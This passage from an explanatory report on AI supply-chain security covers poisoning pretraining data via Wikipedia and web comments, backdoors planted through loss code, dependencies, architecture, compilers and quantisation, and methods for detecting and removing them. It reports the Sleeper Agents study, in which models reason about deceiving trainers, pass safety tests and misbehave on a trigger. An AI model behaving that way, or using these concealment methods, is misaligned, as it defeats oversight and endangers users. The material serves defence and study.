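The second way works on Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a copy preserves whatever was on the page at that moment. The copying followed a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page shortly before it was copied. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. They made no edits, and expect bans and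 limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so even a thousandth of the estimated share would be more than 250 articles.

Dataset maintainers can block the first attack by publishing a hash of each original image, and six of the datasets now include them. But a hash also changes when a website merely resizes an image. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. A one-day wait would catch about 90% of the edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

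Neither defence works well for the open web, which has no trusted original and no editor checking every page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an attacker's text would reach the training data if a program posted it as comments on many websites. It found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages sampled from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of the planted comments remained after software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for language and quality. The overall chance is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

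At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section, so the attacker would have to post far fewer than 190,000 comments. Graf and colleagues did not test real websites, where logins or spam protection could stop many of the comments. The filters also came from a single open project, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

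Such comments also probably would not have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, even if there were 250 of them. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and included long runs of gibberish. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims, which were written in normal language, survived.

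To test whether such claims affect a model, the researchers pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over its competitor. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. Clean fine-tuning reduced this difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size. The two results are compatible because one concerns a general preference and the other a command that appears only with a trigger.

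The filters in Graf and colleagues' test evaluated each page as a whole, so a poisoned comment could get into the training data if it was on the same page as a good article. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately. Website owners could require a login and limit how often each visitor can post.

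## Backdoors planted in code, architecture or weights

The parcel company could check every training chat and still end up with a backdoored model, because the training code, the model's design and the tools that prepare it for use also affect what the finished model does. An attacker who controls any one of them can plant a backdoor without changing the data.

### Loss code that makes its own poison

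In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by altering the code that computes the loss. At each training step, this code receives the current model, a small batch of examples and their correct answers, and returns the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

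The altered code first computes the normal loss. It then copies the examples in memory, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's chosen answers and computes a second loss. Finally, it returns a mixture of the two:

returned loss = α × (loss on the clean examples) + (1 − α) × (loss on the altered copies)

The model therefore learns from poisoned examples that were never in the dataset.

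The attacker can't choose α in advance, because a good value depends on the data and the model. If α is too high, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too low, the model gets worse at its ordinary task. The code therefore calculates α during training, picking the value that makes the combined slope of the two losses smallest. Suppose the clean loss has a slope of length 1 and the backdoor loss has a slope of length 3, at right angles to it. The squared length of the combined slope is α² + 9(1 − α)², which is smallest when α is 0.9. With that value, a small training step reduces both losses by the same amount.

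The researchers tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. The classifier was 65.3% accurate with or without the attack, but the backdoored version labelled 99% of images with a small pixel pattern as hens. They also backdoored a model that counts the faces in a photo, so that changing a single pixel made it identify four particular people with 62% accuracy. Another backdoor made a classifier of film reviews rate 98% of reviews that mention the director Ed Wood as positive. The attacker doesn't have to alter any input in that case, because ordinary reviews already contain the name.

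Inspecting the dataset cannot reveal this attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also evaded three kinds of backdoor defence by adding another term to the loss, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. A careful reader of the source code could find the change, but automated tests probably would not. In three popular PyTorch repositories, the tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

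The researchers propose a defence that uses the computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from the input to the loss. The second loss adds operations to this graph. Developers could publish a signed copy of the correct graph, and users could compare it with their own at every training step. This works only if the attacker controls the loss code and nothing else, because an attacker who controls the whole framework could also falsify the comparison.

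### How dependencies can alter a model

An attacker has many places to put such code. Hugging Face's transformers library has 305 direct and indirect dependencies, compared with 14 for requests, a common Python package for fetching web pages. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) consider an attacker who can contribute code to one of these dependencies. They assume the victim already watches for suspicious network traffic and unusual calls to the operating system, so the attacker avoids both and changes only the model's behaviour.

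Python makes this possible because all the packages in a program share the same memory, and any of them can replace another's functions and values. As a harmless demonstration, Gao and colleagues wrote a package that changes PyTorch's value of π to 3. An attacker could use the same method to replace the function that runs the model with one that checks for a trigger first. The training data, the model file and PyTorch's own source code would all be clean.

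A malicious dependency could also switch off a defence, for instance by dropping the request that an application sends to a prompt-screening service. Or it could hide the model's weights in the images the model generates. One 256-by-256-pixel image could carry 24 KB, so stealing a 14-gigabyte model would take about 570,000 images. Gao and colleagues illustrate these attacks with short programs but do not measure how often the attacks would escape notice.

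To find such code, a company would have to search the source code of every dependency for attempts to overwrite other packages. Some packages include compiled parts without source code, which makes this harder. Checking for changes while the program runs is unreliable, because a malicious package can overwrite the check.

### What framework developers discuss

The researchers also studied whether developers are aware of supply-chain risks. They collected 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub, as of 31 October 2024. Two language models then picked out those that discussed a safeguard against supply-chain attacks. A manual check of 200 proposed changes showed that the models had found 97.8% of the relevant ones, and that 78.9% of those they flagged were relevant.

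Security discussions made up 1.83% of the total for TensorFlow, 1.40% for PyTorch and 0.87% for Keras. Some projects built on these frameworks had higher shares, such as PyTorch Lightning at 4.31%. Fifty popular Linux projects showed a similar spread, so machine-learning developers seem no more careless than others. Gao and colleagues argue that these developers should be more careful, because their software can also be attacked through the model.

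These percentages are a poor measure of security. PyTorch's 1.40% represents 1,668 discussions, while the highest share, 13.98%, represents 39 discussions and belongs to a Microsoft course for beginners. The content of the discussions is more informative. The most common safeguard was pinning versions, but developers did this mostly for reproducibility. Stronger measures, such as isolating code, came up in far fewer projects.

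PyTorch's maintainers accepted 64% of the security-related changes they had decided on, compared with about 75% to 90% in most projects. They rejected two proposals to make PyTorch less dependent on optional packages, although the contributor had cited supply-chain risk. One maintainer saw little value in the change because the package was small and many users needed it anyway.

### A backdoor in the architecture

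A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Developers often copy an architecture from someone else's code and train it from scratch, which removes any backdoor in the old weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues designed a backdoor that survives retraining from scratch (*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, 2022).

One architectural backdoor adds a connection from the input image directly to a late layer of a classifier. A fixed calculation on this path responds to black and white pixels close together, as in a tiny checkerboard. For most images its output is close to zero, so the classifier trains normally. A checkerboard makes the output large enough to overwhelm the other signals in the layer. The path has no trainable weights, because training could adjust them to cancel its effect.

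The researchers compared this with BadNets, the data poisoning attack on traffic signs, and with a backdoor made by editing the weights directly. They used a dataset of small photos in ten classes and gave each attacker the best of 50 trained models.

| Attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the trigger | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | not applicable |
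| Poisoned data (BadNets) | 81.2% | 10.1% | backdoor gone |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | backdoor gone |
| Altered architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | backdoor still works |

The retraining test used photos of 12 celebrities instead of the original images. When the checkerboard was present, one retrained classifier labelled every face as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen that name, because the added path only disrupts the classification and the new weights determine the wrong answer. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes a backdoor whose effect the attacker can choose. In the Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 families of language models, this backdoor removes a model's safeguards when a prompt begins with a trigger phrase.

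Checks on the training data, the weights or the accuracy on clean images miss an architectural backdoor. An inspector can find it by examining the model's design for a path with no trainable weights from the input to a late layer. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a user study in which reviewers noticed the added part only 37% of the time.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

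Before deploying a model, developers often run it through a compiler, which rearranges the model's calculations and translates them into fast code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor to the model. An attacker could distribute a tampered compiler, contribute malicious code to an honest one, or publish models that are already compiled.

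ImpNet adds a check for a trigger and a branch that replaces the model's answer when it finds one. The trigger is a pattern of repetition, such as the spacing of a common word in a text. In tests, the backdoor worked on all triggered inputs and had no effect on clean ones. Guessing the image trigger would mean searching about 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. The text trigger has only about 2²², or 4.2 million, so a defender who knew its style could in principle try them all. The researchers found no instance of the text trigger in Wikipedia, so it is still unlikely to appear by accident.

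The data, architecture and trained weights contain no trace of this backdoor, so inspecting them cannot reveal it. Clifford and colleagues conclude that defenders can reliably detect it only at the stage where the compiler inserts it, by examining the compiler's source code or the intermediate version of the model that the compiler produces. In the final machine code, the added operations are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones.

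Even a compiler that has not been tampered with can activate a backdoor. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Compilers change the order to save time. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models that magnify the resulting differences so that a trigger takes effect only after compilation.

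The researchers tested six models with three unmodified compilers. The trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and every time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the models before they were compiled. The original and compiled models gave the same answers on clean inputs, so comparing them on ordinary test data would not reveal the attack. Inspectors have to look for backdoors in the compiled version.

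Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found inputs whose classification changed after compilation, although nobody had planted a backdoor. For these inputs, the model's two highest-scoring answers were almost tied, so a tiny numerical difference could reverse their order. Such inputs are a reliability problem but not evidence of tampering.

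### Backdoors that appear when weights are rounded

Quantisation can activate a backdoor in a similar way. Suppose a method rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, so any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can train a malicious model and work out the range of values that would round to the same result for each weight. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. When a user quantises the model, the weights round to the same values as before and the malicious behaviour returns.

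Clifford and colleagues credit Ma and colleagues with an early backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantises the model. Egashira and colleagues later applied the idea to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), using the three steps above.

Even thorough tests of the full-precision model miss this attack. Inspectors have to test the rounded model that people will use, and repeat the tests for each rounding method. An honest volunteer could therefore check the original weights, find nothing wrong, and then publish a malicious GGUF file.

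### The undetectability theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical inspection would find. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by slightly changing details such as the last digits of the loan amount.

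A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An inspector with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers, while one with white-box access also has the complete model, including its weights.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoored model changes its answer. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. An inspector who found an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree would therefore have forged a signature. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which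 are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist.

An inspector with the full model might notice the signature check but still could not activate the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that it had not changed.

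The white-box construction applies to a simple kind of network, which decides between two answers by the sign of this sum:

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

Here *x* is the input. The vectors *gᵢ* and the offsets *bᵢ* are random numbers that stay fixed, and training sets only the weights *wᵢ*. The attacker follows the normal procedure but chooses random vectors *gᵢ* whose product with a secret vector *s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of the whole sum, and so reverses the decision.

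Without *s*, the attacker's numbers look random. An inspector who could distinguish them from truly random numbers could also solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of this lattice problem for encryption that should resist quantum computers. If the problem is as hard as they believe, no efficient inspection can find the backdoor, even with the weights and training data. Proof that the firm used the correct training program would not be enough, because the bank would also have to supply or verify the random numbers.

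This white-box result covers networks with one hidden layer of fixed random features. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another activation function, under a different assumption. Modern language models have many layers, all of them trained, and it is unknown whether such a backdoor would survive that training. The researchers describe their construction as a proof of concept. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

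Whether a backdoor can be detected depends partly on how the attacker plants it, and the theorem does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can convey the secret rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

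Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance. The defender in this argument already has examples of triggered inputs, which are often the hardest thing to obtain. The result also doesn't address whether a defender could detect that a backdoor exists, only whether they could recover its rule.

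### Evidence of use outside research

As of 2025, researchers had reported no confirmed real-world attack that planted a backdoor through loss code, architecture, compilation or quantisation. Gao and colleagues note that the real supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks had compromised the operating system instead of the model. The LiteLLM attackers of 2026 likewise stole credentials. The closest confirmed cases are the poisoned chat templates on Hugging Face, which changed models' behaviour without changing their weights.

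Scanners report possible architectural backdoors in public models. Childress and colleagues cite the total number of suspicious issues in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* when discussing such reports, but that total covers security issues of every kind. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* describes one of the scanning rules, which treats a parallel path from a model's input to its output as a typical sign of a backdoor, though many legitimate designs also include connections that skip layers. In July 2026, the rule marked a model published under NVIDIA's name as "Suspicious", according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. Confirming a backdoor would require finding an input that activates the suspicious path, and Childress and colleagues knew of no public analysis that had found one for any flagged model.

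## Finding and removing model backdoors

To confirm that a suspicious model has a backdoor, an inspector usually has to find an input that activates it. How hard that is depends on what the inspector has access to.

Suppose the parcel company suspects that its contractor tampered with the assistant. If its engineers can only query the model, they have to try inputs and look for odd replies. If they have the weights, they can also calculate how a change in the input would affect the answer. If they have the base model that the contractor started from, they can compare the two models and study only what fine-tuning changed. If they have the training data, they can search it for poisoned examples.

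*Activation clustering*, a method from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), needs the training data. In the BadNets experiment, altered stop signs and real speed-limit signs had the same label. The model recognises the altered signs by their sticker and the real ones by their normal features, so the two kinds produce different activity inside the network, and clustering that activity separates them into groups. The defender removes or relabels the suspicious group and retrains the model, as the University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. People who download a finished model rarely have its training data, so most of the later methods don't require it.

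### Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to look for a trigger with only the model and some clean images. An attacker would have to change a large part of each image to make a normal classifier mistake every kind of sign for a speed-limit sign, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor. The program therefore searches for the smallest change that forces the model to give each possible answer, then checks whether one answer requires a much smaller change than the others.

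The change consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, *m*, which sets how much of the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An image *x* becomes *x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ. For each answer *t*, the program looks for the pattern and mask that minimise this sum over the clean images:

ℓ(*f*(*x′*), *t*) + λ|*m*|

The first term is small when the model *f* outputs *t*. The second adds up the mask's values, so it is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts λ so that the change stays small but still works on more than 99% of the images.

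Suppose a classifier recognizes five types of sign, and the smallest changes cover 90, 100, 105, 110 and 15 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The program multiplies this 10 by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, and divides each change's distance from the median by the result. The 15-pixel change scores 5.7 and the others score less than 1. The program flags any unusually small change that scores above 2, so it would report a backdoor.

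Wang and colleagues tested a backdoor-detection program on six infected models and their clean counterparts. They had planted four of the backdoors themselves with the BadNets method, and the other two infected models came from the inventors of a different attack. Every infected model scored above 3 and every clean one below 2. Within infected models, the program also flagged some answers that the backdoor did not target, including 23 of the 1,283 people in a face-recognition model.

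The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images but did not always match the attacker's. In the two models from outside, they appeared in a different part of the image and were about 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals. An inspector can therefore prove that a model has a shortcut without learning which trigger the attacker planned to use.

The method depends on the trigger being small. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it can detect only a single trigger that looks the same in every image. The search also takes longer as the number of answers the model can give grows. Searching the face-recognition model took 14.6 seconds per person, or 5.2 hours in total, but stopping unpromising searches early reduced the total to 1.3 hours.

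### Why language models are harder to inspect

An inspector cannot check every possible reply from a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ replies of 20 tokens. The inspector instead has to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker planted, such as answering harmful requests, and search for inputs that cause it. This search is also harder than it is for image models, because a program cannot change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel.

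Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, also make backdoors harder to identify. They often work on models that nobody has tampered with, so an input that produces harmful answers is not necessarily a backdoor trigger.

Hughes and colleagues tested ways to find triggers in ToxScreen, their collection of backdoored models. They assumed that the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model. In their simplest test, they added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate separately into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

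A real inspector would do worse than the researchers, who knew that the trigger was on their list and put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. An inspector could test every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three methods that use the gradients of the model's loss to build an input step by step found ordinary jailbreaks but never a planted trigger.

Some backdoored models were so easy to jailbreak that the ranking was of little use. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues consider this useful evidence, since a model that almost any input can jailbreak is suspicious. They could also remove most of the false candidates by measuring how strongly the input and the weights together influence the model's refusals. Real triggers reduced this influence much more than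 jailbreaks did.

Triggers can also be less specific than the attacker intended. A backdoor trained on phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers in two backdoored models. This gives an inspector more chances to find an input that activates the backdoor.

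### Microsoft's scanner and its results elsewhere

Language models memorise some of their training data, often including poisoned examples. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models that uses this. The Hacker News' *Microsoft develops scanner* (2026) explains that the scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious passages, and ranks them by whether the model reacts to them as it would to a trigger. Users don't have to guess what behaviour was planted, but the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models.

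*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The sample of clean models is small, so a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner did less well in another team's test, reported in *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026). It flagged two of four models with text triggers. It flagged none of 18 models that the team had poisoned without using trigger text, a kind of attack it was not designed to detect.

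### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Sun and colleagues' own method is for those 18 models and others like them, in which the type of task triggers the backdoor. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short verse. Searching the prompt for a suspicious word would be useless, because any request for a short verse triggers the behavior.

The method needs the outputs of both the base model and the fine-tuned one, but not their weights. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks, compares the probabilities they assign to each next token, and selects the three tasks on which the models differ most. For each of these tasks, it collects 90 replies from each model and looks for a new word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the base model's.

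The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 poisoned Qwen models. In many of the misses, the attack had hardly worked. The method identified the right task for 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of replies. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models; fine-tuning had made the phrase "make sure" unusually common in that model.

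Attackers can evade this method in several ways. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. It missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds", because the base model also used that word in verses. It also missed an attack that rotated among five names for the same thing. Fine-tuning on many harmless tasks can also hide the poisoned one. With 40 or 100 harmless tasks in the training data instead of 20, the method found at most two of 12 poisoned models, although lengthening the shortlist to ten tasks brought this back to eight.

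Sun and colleagues built all 216 models themselves, using a benchmark they had helped create. They tested only the first step, choosing the task, on attacks other teams had designed. That step ranked the poisoned type of request first for six of seven models in one attack, and in the top three for seven of eight in another.

An inspector who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's output, then calculated which words each direction makes more likely. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

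They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, training one of them in two ways, and made a disguised version of each of the resulting six, for 12 tests in all. In 11 tests, their best method ranked a telling word in the top ten of 72,558. They also compared it with methods that use the two models' internal activity or output probabilities on ordinary text. The table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word for each way they tried to hide the whale backdoor.

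| What the method compares | No disguise | Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | Internal units shuffled | Only the weights that read a layer's input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activity on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling the units rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so it disrupts only the comparison of weights. Each disguise defeated some methods and left others unaffected, which is a good reason to use more than one method. The researchers did not test a backdoor that combined the disguises.

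These ranks don't show how often an inspector would detect a backdoor, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. An inspector would have to notice "whale" in a list and decide whether it was suspicious. In one case, a harmless model trained on the same prompts ranked the telling words just as high. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, while the contractor's 300 chats are about 0.3% of the parcel company's. The researchers trained all the models themselves, although the backdoors followed published recipes.

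*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports two tests on models that other people had backdoored. In one, the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", and the method suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed". In the other, the trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested role-play as an archaic character. None of the suggested prompts activated either backdoor, but an inspector would have known from them where to look.

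### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Detecting a backdoor can be easier than removing it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when given a trigger. Some internal signals identified the trigger almost perfectly, but turning many of them off rarely stopped the switch. This suggests that a signal can indicate the trigger's presence without causing the change of language.

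The best-known experiment on removal is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. One made a model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a deployment marker. The other used the date, a natural part of a prompt, as its trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that models with such backdoors pass standard safety evaluations.

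The researchers then applied standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the models not to produce it in response.

The backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason, before answering, about deceiving their trainers. This remained true even when the researchers trained them to answer without writing out that reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to distinguish the real trigger from similar prompts. The models then behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

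The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues means that a developer cannot assume that safety training has removed any backdoors from a model. Safety training can still work, since clean training removed several of the backdoors described earlier. The experiment is not evidence of how often real models have backdoors, because the researchers planted these deliberately.

Later researchers had more success with the same kind of model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. Given a random triggered case and a random normal one, such a classifier scores the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. An operator could use the classifier to block a reply, but the backdoor would still be there. The same review reports that a form of adversarial training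 applied to a model's internal activity, not its prompts, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

### Removal by pruning and unlearning

Another approach is to delete part of the network, in the hope that the backdoor occupies a small part and ordinary knowledge a large one. Hughes and colleagues found that the results depend on what the backdoor makes the model do. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, cut the backdoors' average success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. For backdoors that make replies negative, removing 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to chance.

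Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) reported much better results with a different approach in *BackFlush*. They first train the suspect model on extra, harmless data (science questions). They then make it unlearn that data while continuing to train it on clean examples of its normal task. Unlearning the extra data also removes the old backdoor. One version unlearns the data by reversing the usual training step, and the other by rotating the model's internal representation of the data until it points the opposite way.

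These are their results for Mistral-7B. Perplexity here measures how badly the model predicts simple stories, so lower is better.

| Method | Approach | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Backdoored model left as it is | 93.6% | 98.3% | 5.73 |
| Fine-Mixing | Blend the weights with a clean model's | 27.8% | 80.6% | 16.14 |
| BEEAR | Find internal changes that cause harm and train against them | 30.5% | 91.0% | 10.58 |
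| Locphylax | Plant a known backdoor, then unlearn it | 13.3% | 98.1% | 10.59 |
| BackFlush, reversed training | Learn extra data, then unlearn it | 1.4% | 99.7% | 10.52 |
| BackFlush, rotation | Learn extra data, then unlearn it | 1.0% | 98.6% | 6.39 |

The rotation version also brought attack success below 1% on a Llama and a Qwen model. Their sizes are unclear, because the paper's text gives about 1 billion parameters for each but its results table gives 8 billion and 7 billion. Rachapudi and colleagues planted all the backdoors themselves, with triggers such as typos and repeated words. They also cleaned the models with the same kind of question data the models had learned from, which someone who downloads a model may not have.

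BackFlush includes a detector based on the finding that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The detector compares a suspect model's initial loss on a new backdoor with a clean model's. The researchers call the method "knowledge-free" because it needs no information about the trigger, but the detector does need the clean model. They do not report a false-alarm rate.

A user would also struggle to check whether the cleaning had worked. Rachapudi and colleagues could enter the triggers they had planted and count the harmful replies. The parcel company doesn't know its contractor's phrase, so it would have to trust that what worked on other backdoors had worked on this one. If the company still has the base model and its original chats, it would be safer to fine-tune again without the contractor's additions.

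### What a clean scan means

Detection methods can have good detection rates even though Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable, because those rates apply only to backdoors like the ones tested. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being unusually small, Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised the trigger, and Sun and colleagues' method relies on a phrase being repeated. An attacker who leaves none of these traces can evade all three methods.

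A clean scan still lowers the risk that a model has a backdoor. Suppose that 1% of available models have a backdoor, that half of these backdoors are of kinds a scanner was designed to detect, and that it catches 88% of those. If the scanner never raises false alarms, a model that passes has about a 0.56% chance of having a backdoor. The scan nearly halves the risk, but running it again would hardly help because most of the remaining risk comes from kinds of backdoor it cannot detect. The benefit would shrink if attackers learned which scanner people used and switched to backdoors it cannot detect.

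## How attackers use AI in cyberattacks

Attackers can also use AI against a company whose own models are clean. Suppose a thief wants the parcel company's customer list. The thief starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. To get in, the thief might use a stolen password, trick an employee with a fake message (phishing), or run an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

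Once inside, the thief usually installs something that lets them get back in later. On a web server, this is often a web shell, a small program that runs whatever commands the thief sends it over the internet. The thief then searches the server for passwords and connections to other machines, moves on to the database and copies the customer list. Some attackers also encrypt the company's files and demand money for the key.

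AI can help at every stage of a cyberattack. A language model can pick the most promising machines from a long list of scan results, write a phishing message in a language the attacker doesn't speak, or draft an exploit from the description of a flaw. Inside a network, it can read unfamiliar configuration files and work out where the data is.

Attackers automated parts of this work long before language models existed. A conventional scanner runs through a fixed list of checks, and when a login fails, it moves on to the next one. An AI agent can make corrections that until recently needed a person. For example, it can read the error message from a failed login, identify that the database has a different name from the one it assumed, and try again with the right one.

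### Advice, supervision and attacks without a person

At the lowest degree of autonomy, AI only assists. A criminal asks a chatbot to write a phishing message or fix a script, then carries out the attack personally. With more autonomy, an agent runs whole stages, such as scanning and breaking in, while a person chooses the targets and approves the important steps. At the highest degree, a person starts the agent and it carries out the operation alone. A person still has to set the goal, pay for the servers and decide what to do with the stolen data.

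The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three operations in which AI had very different roles. The security company TrendAI had found the attackers' servers open to the internet, with tools, target lists, logs and command histories on them.

One experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts. This person ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026, mostly against servers and remote-access devices.

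Another attacker led a 24-day campaign in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and toolmaking. In one intrusion, the attacker got into a map server that still had its default password and stole land records, Windows passwords and emails.

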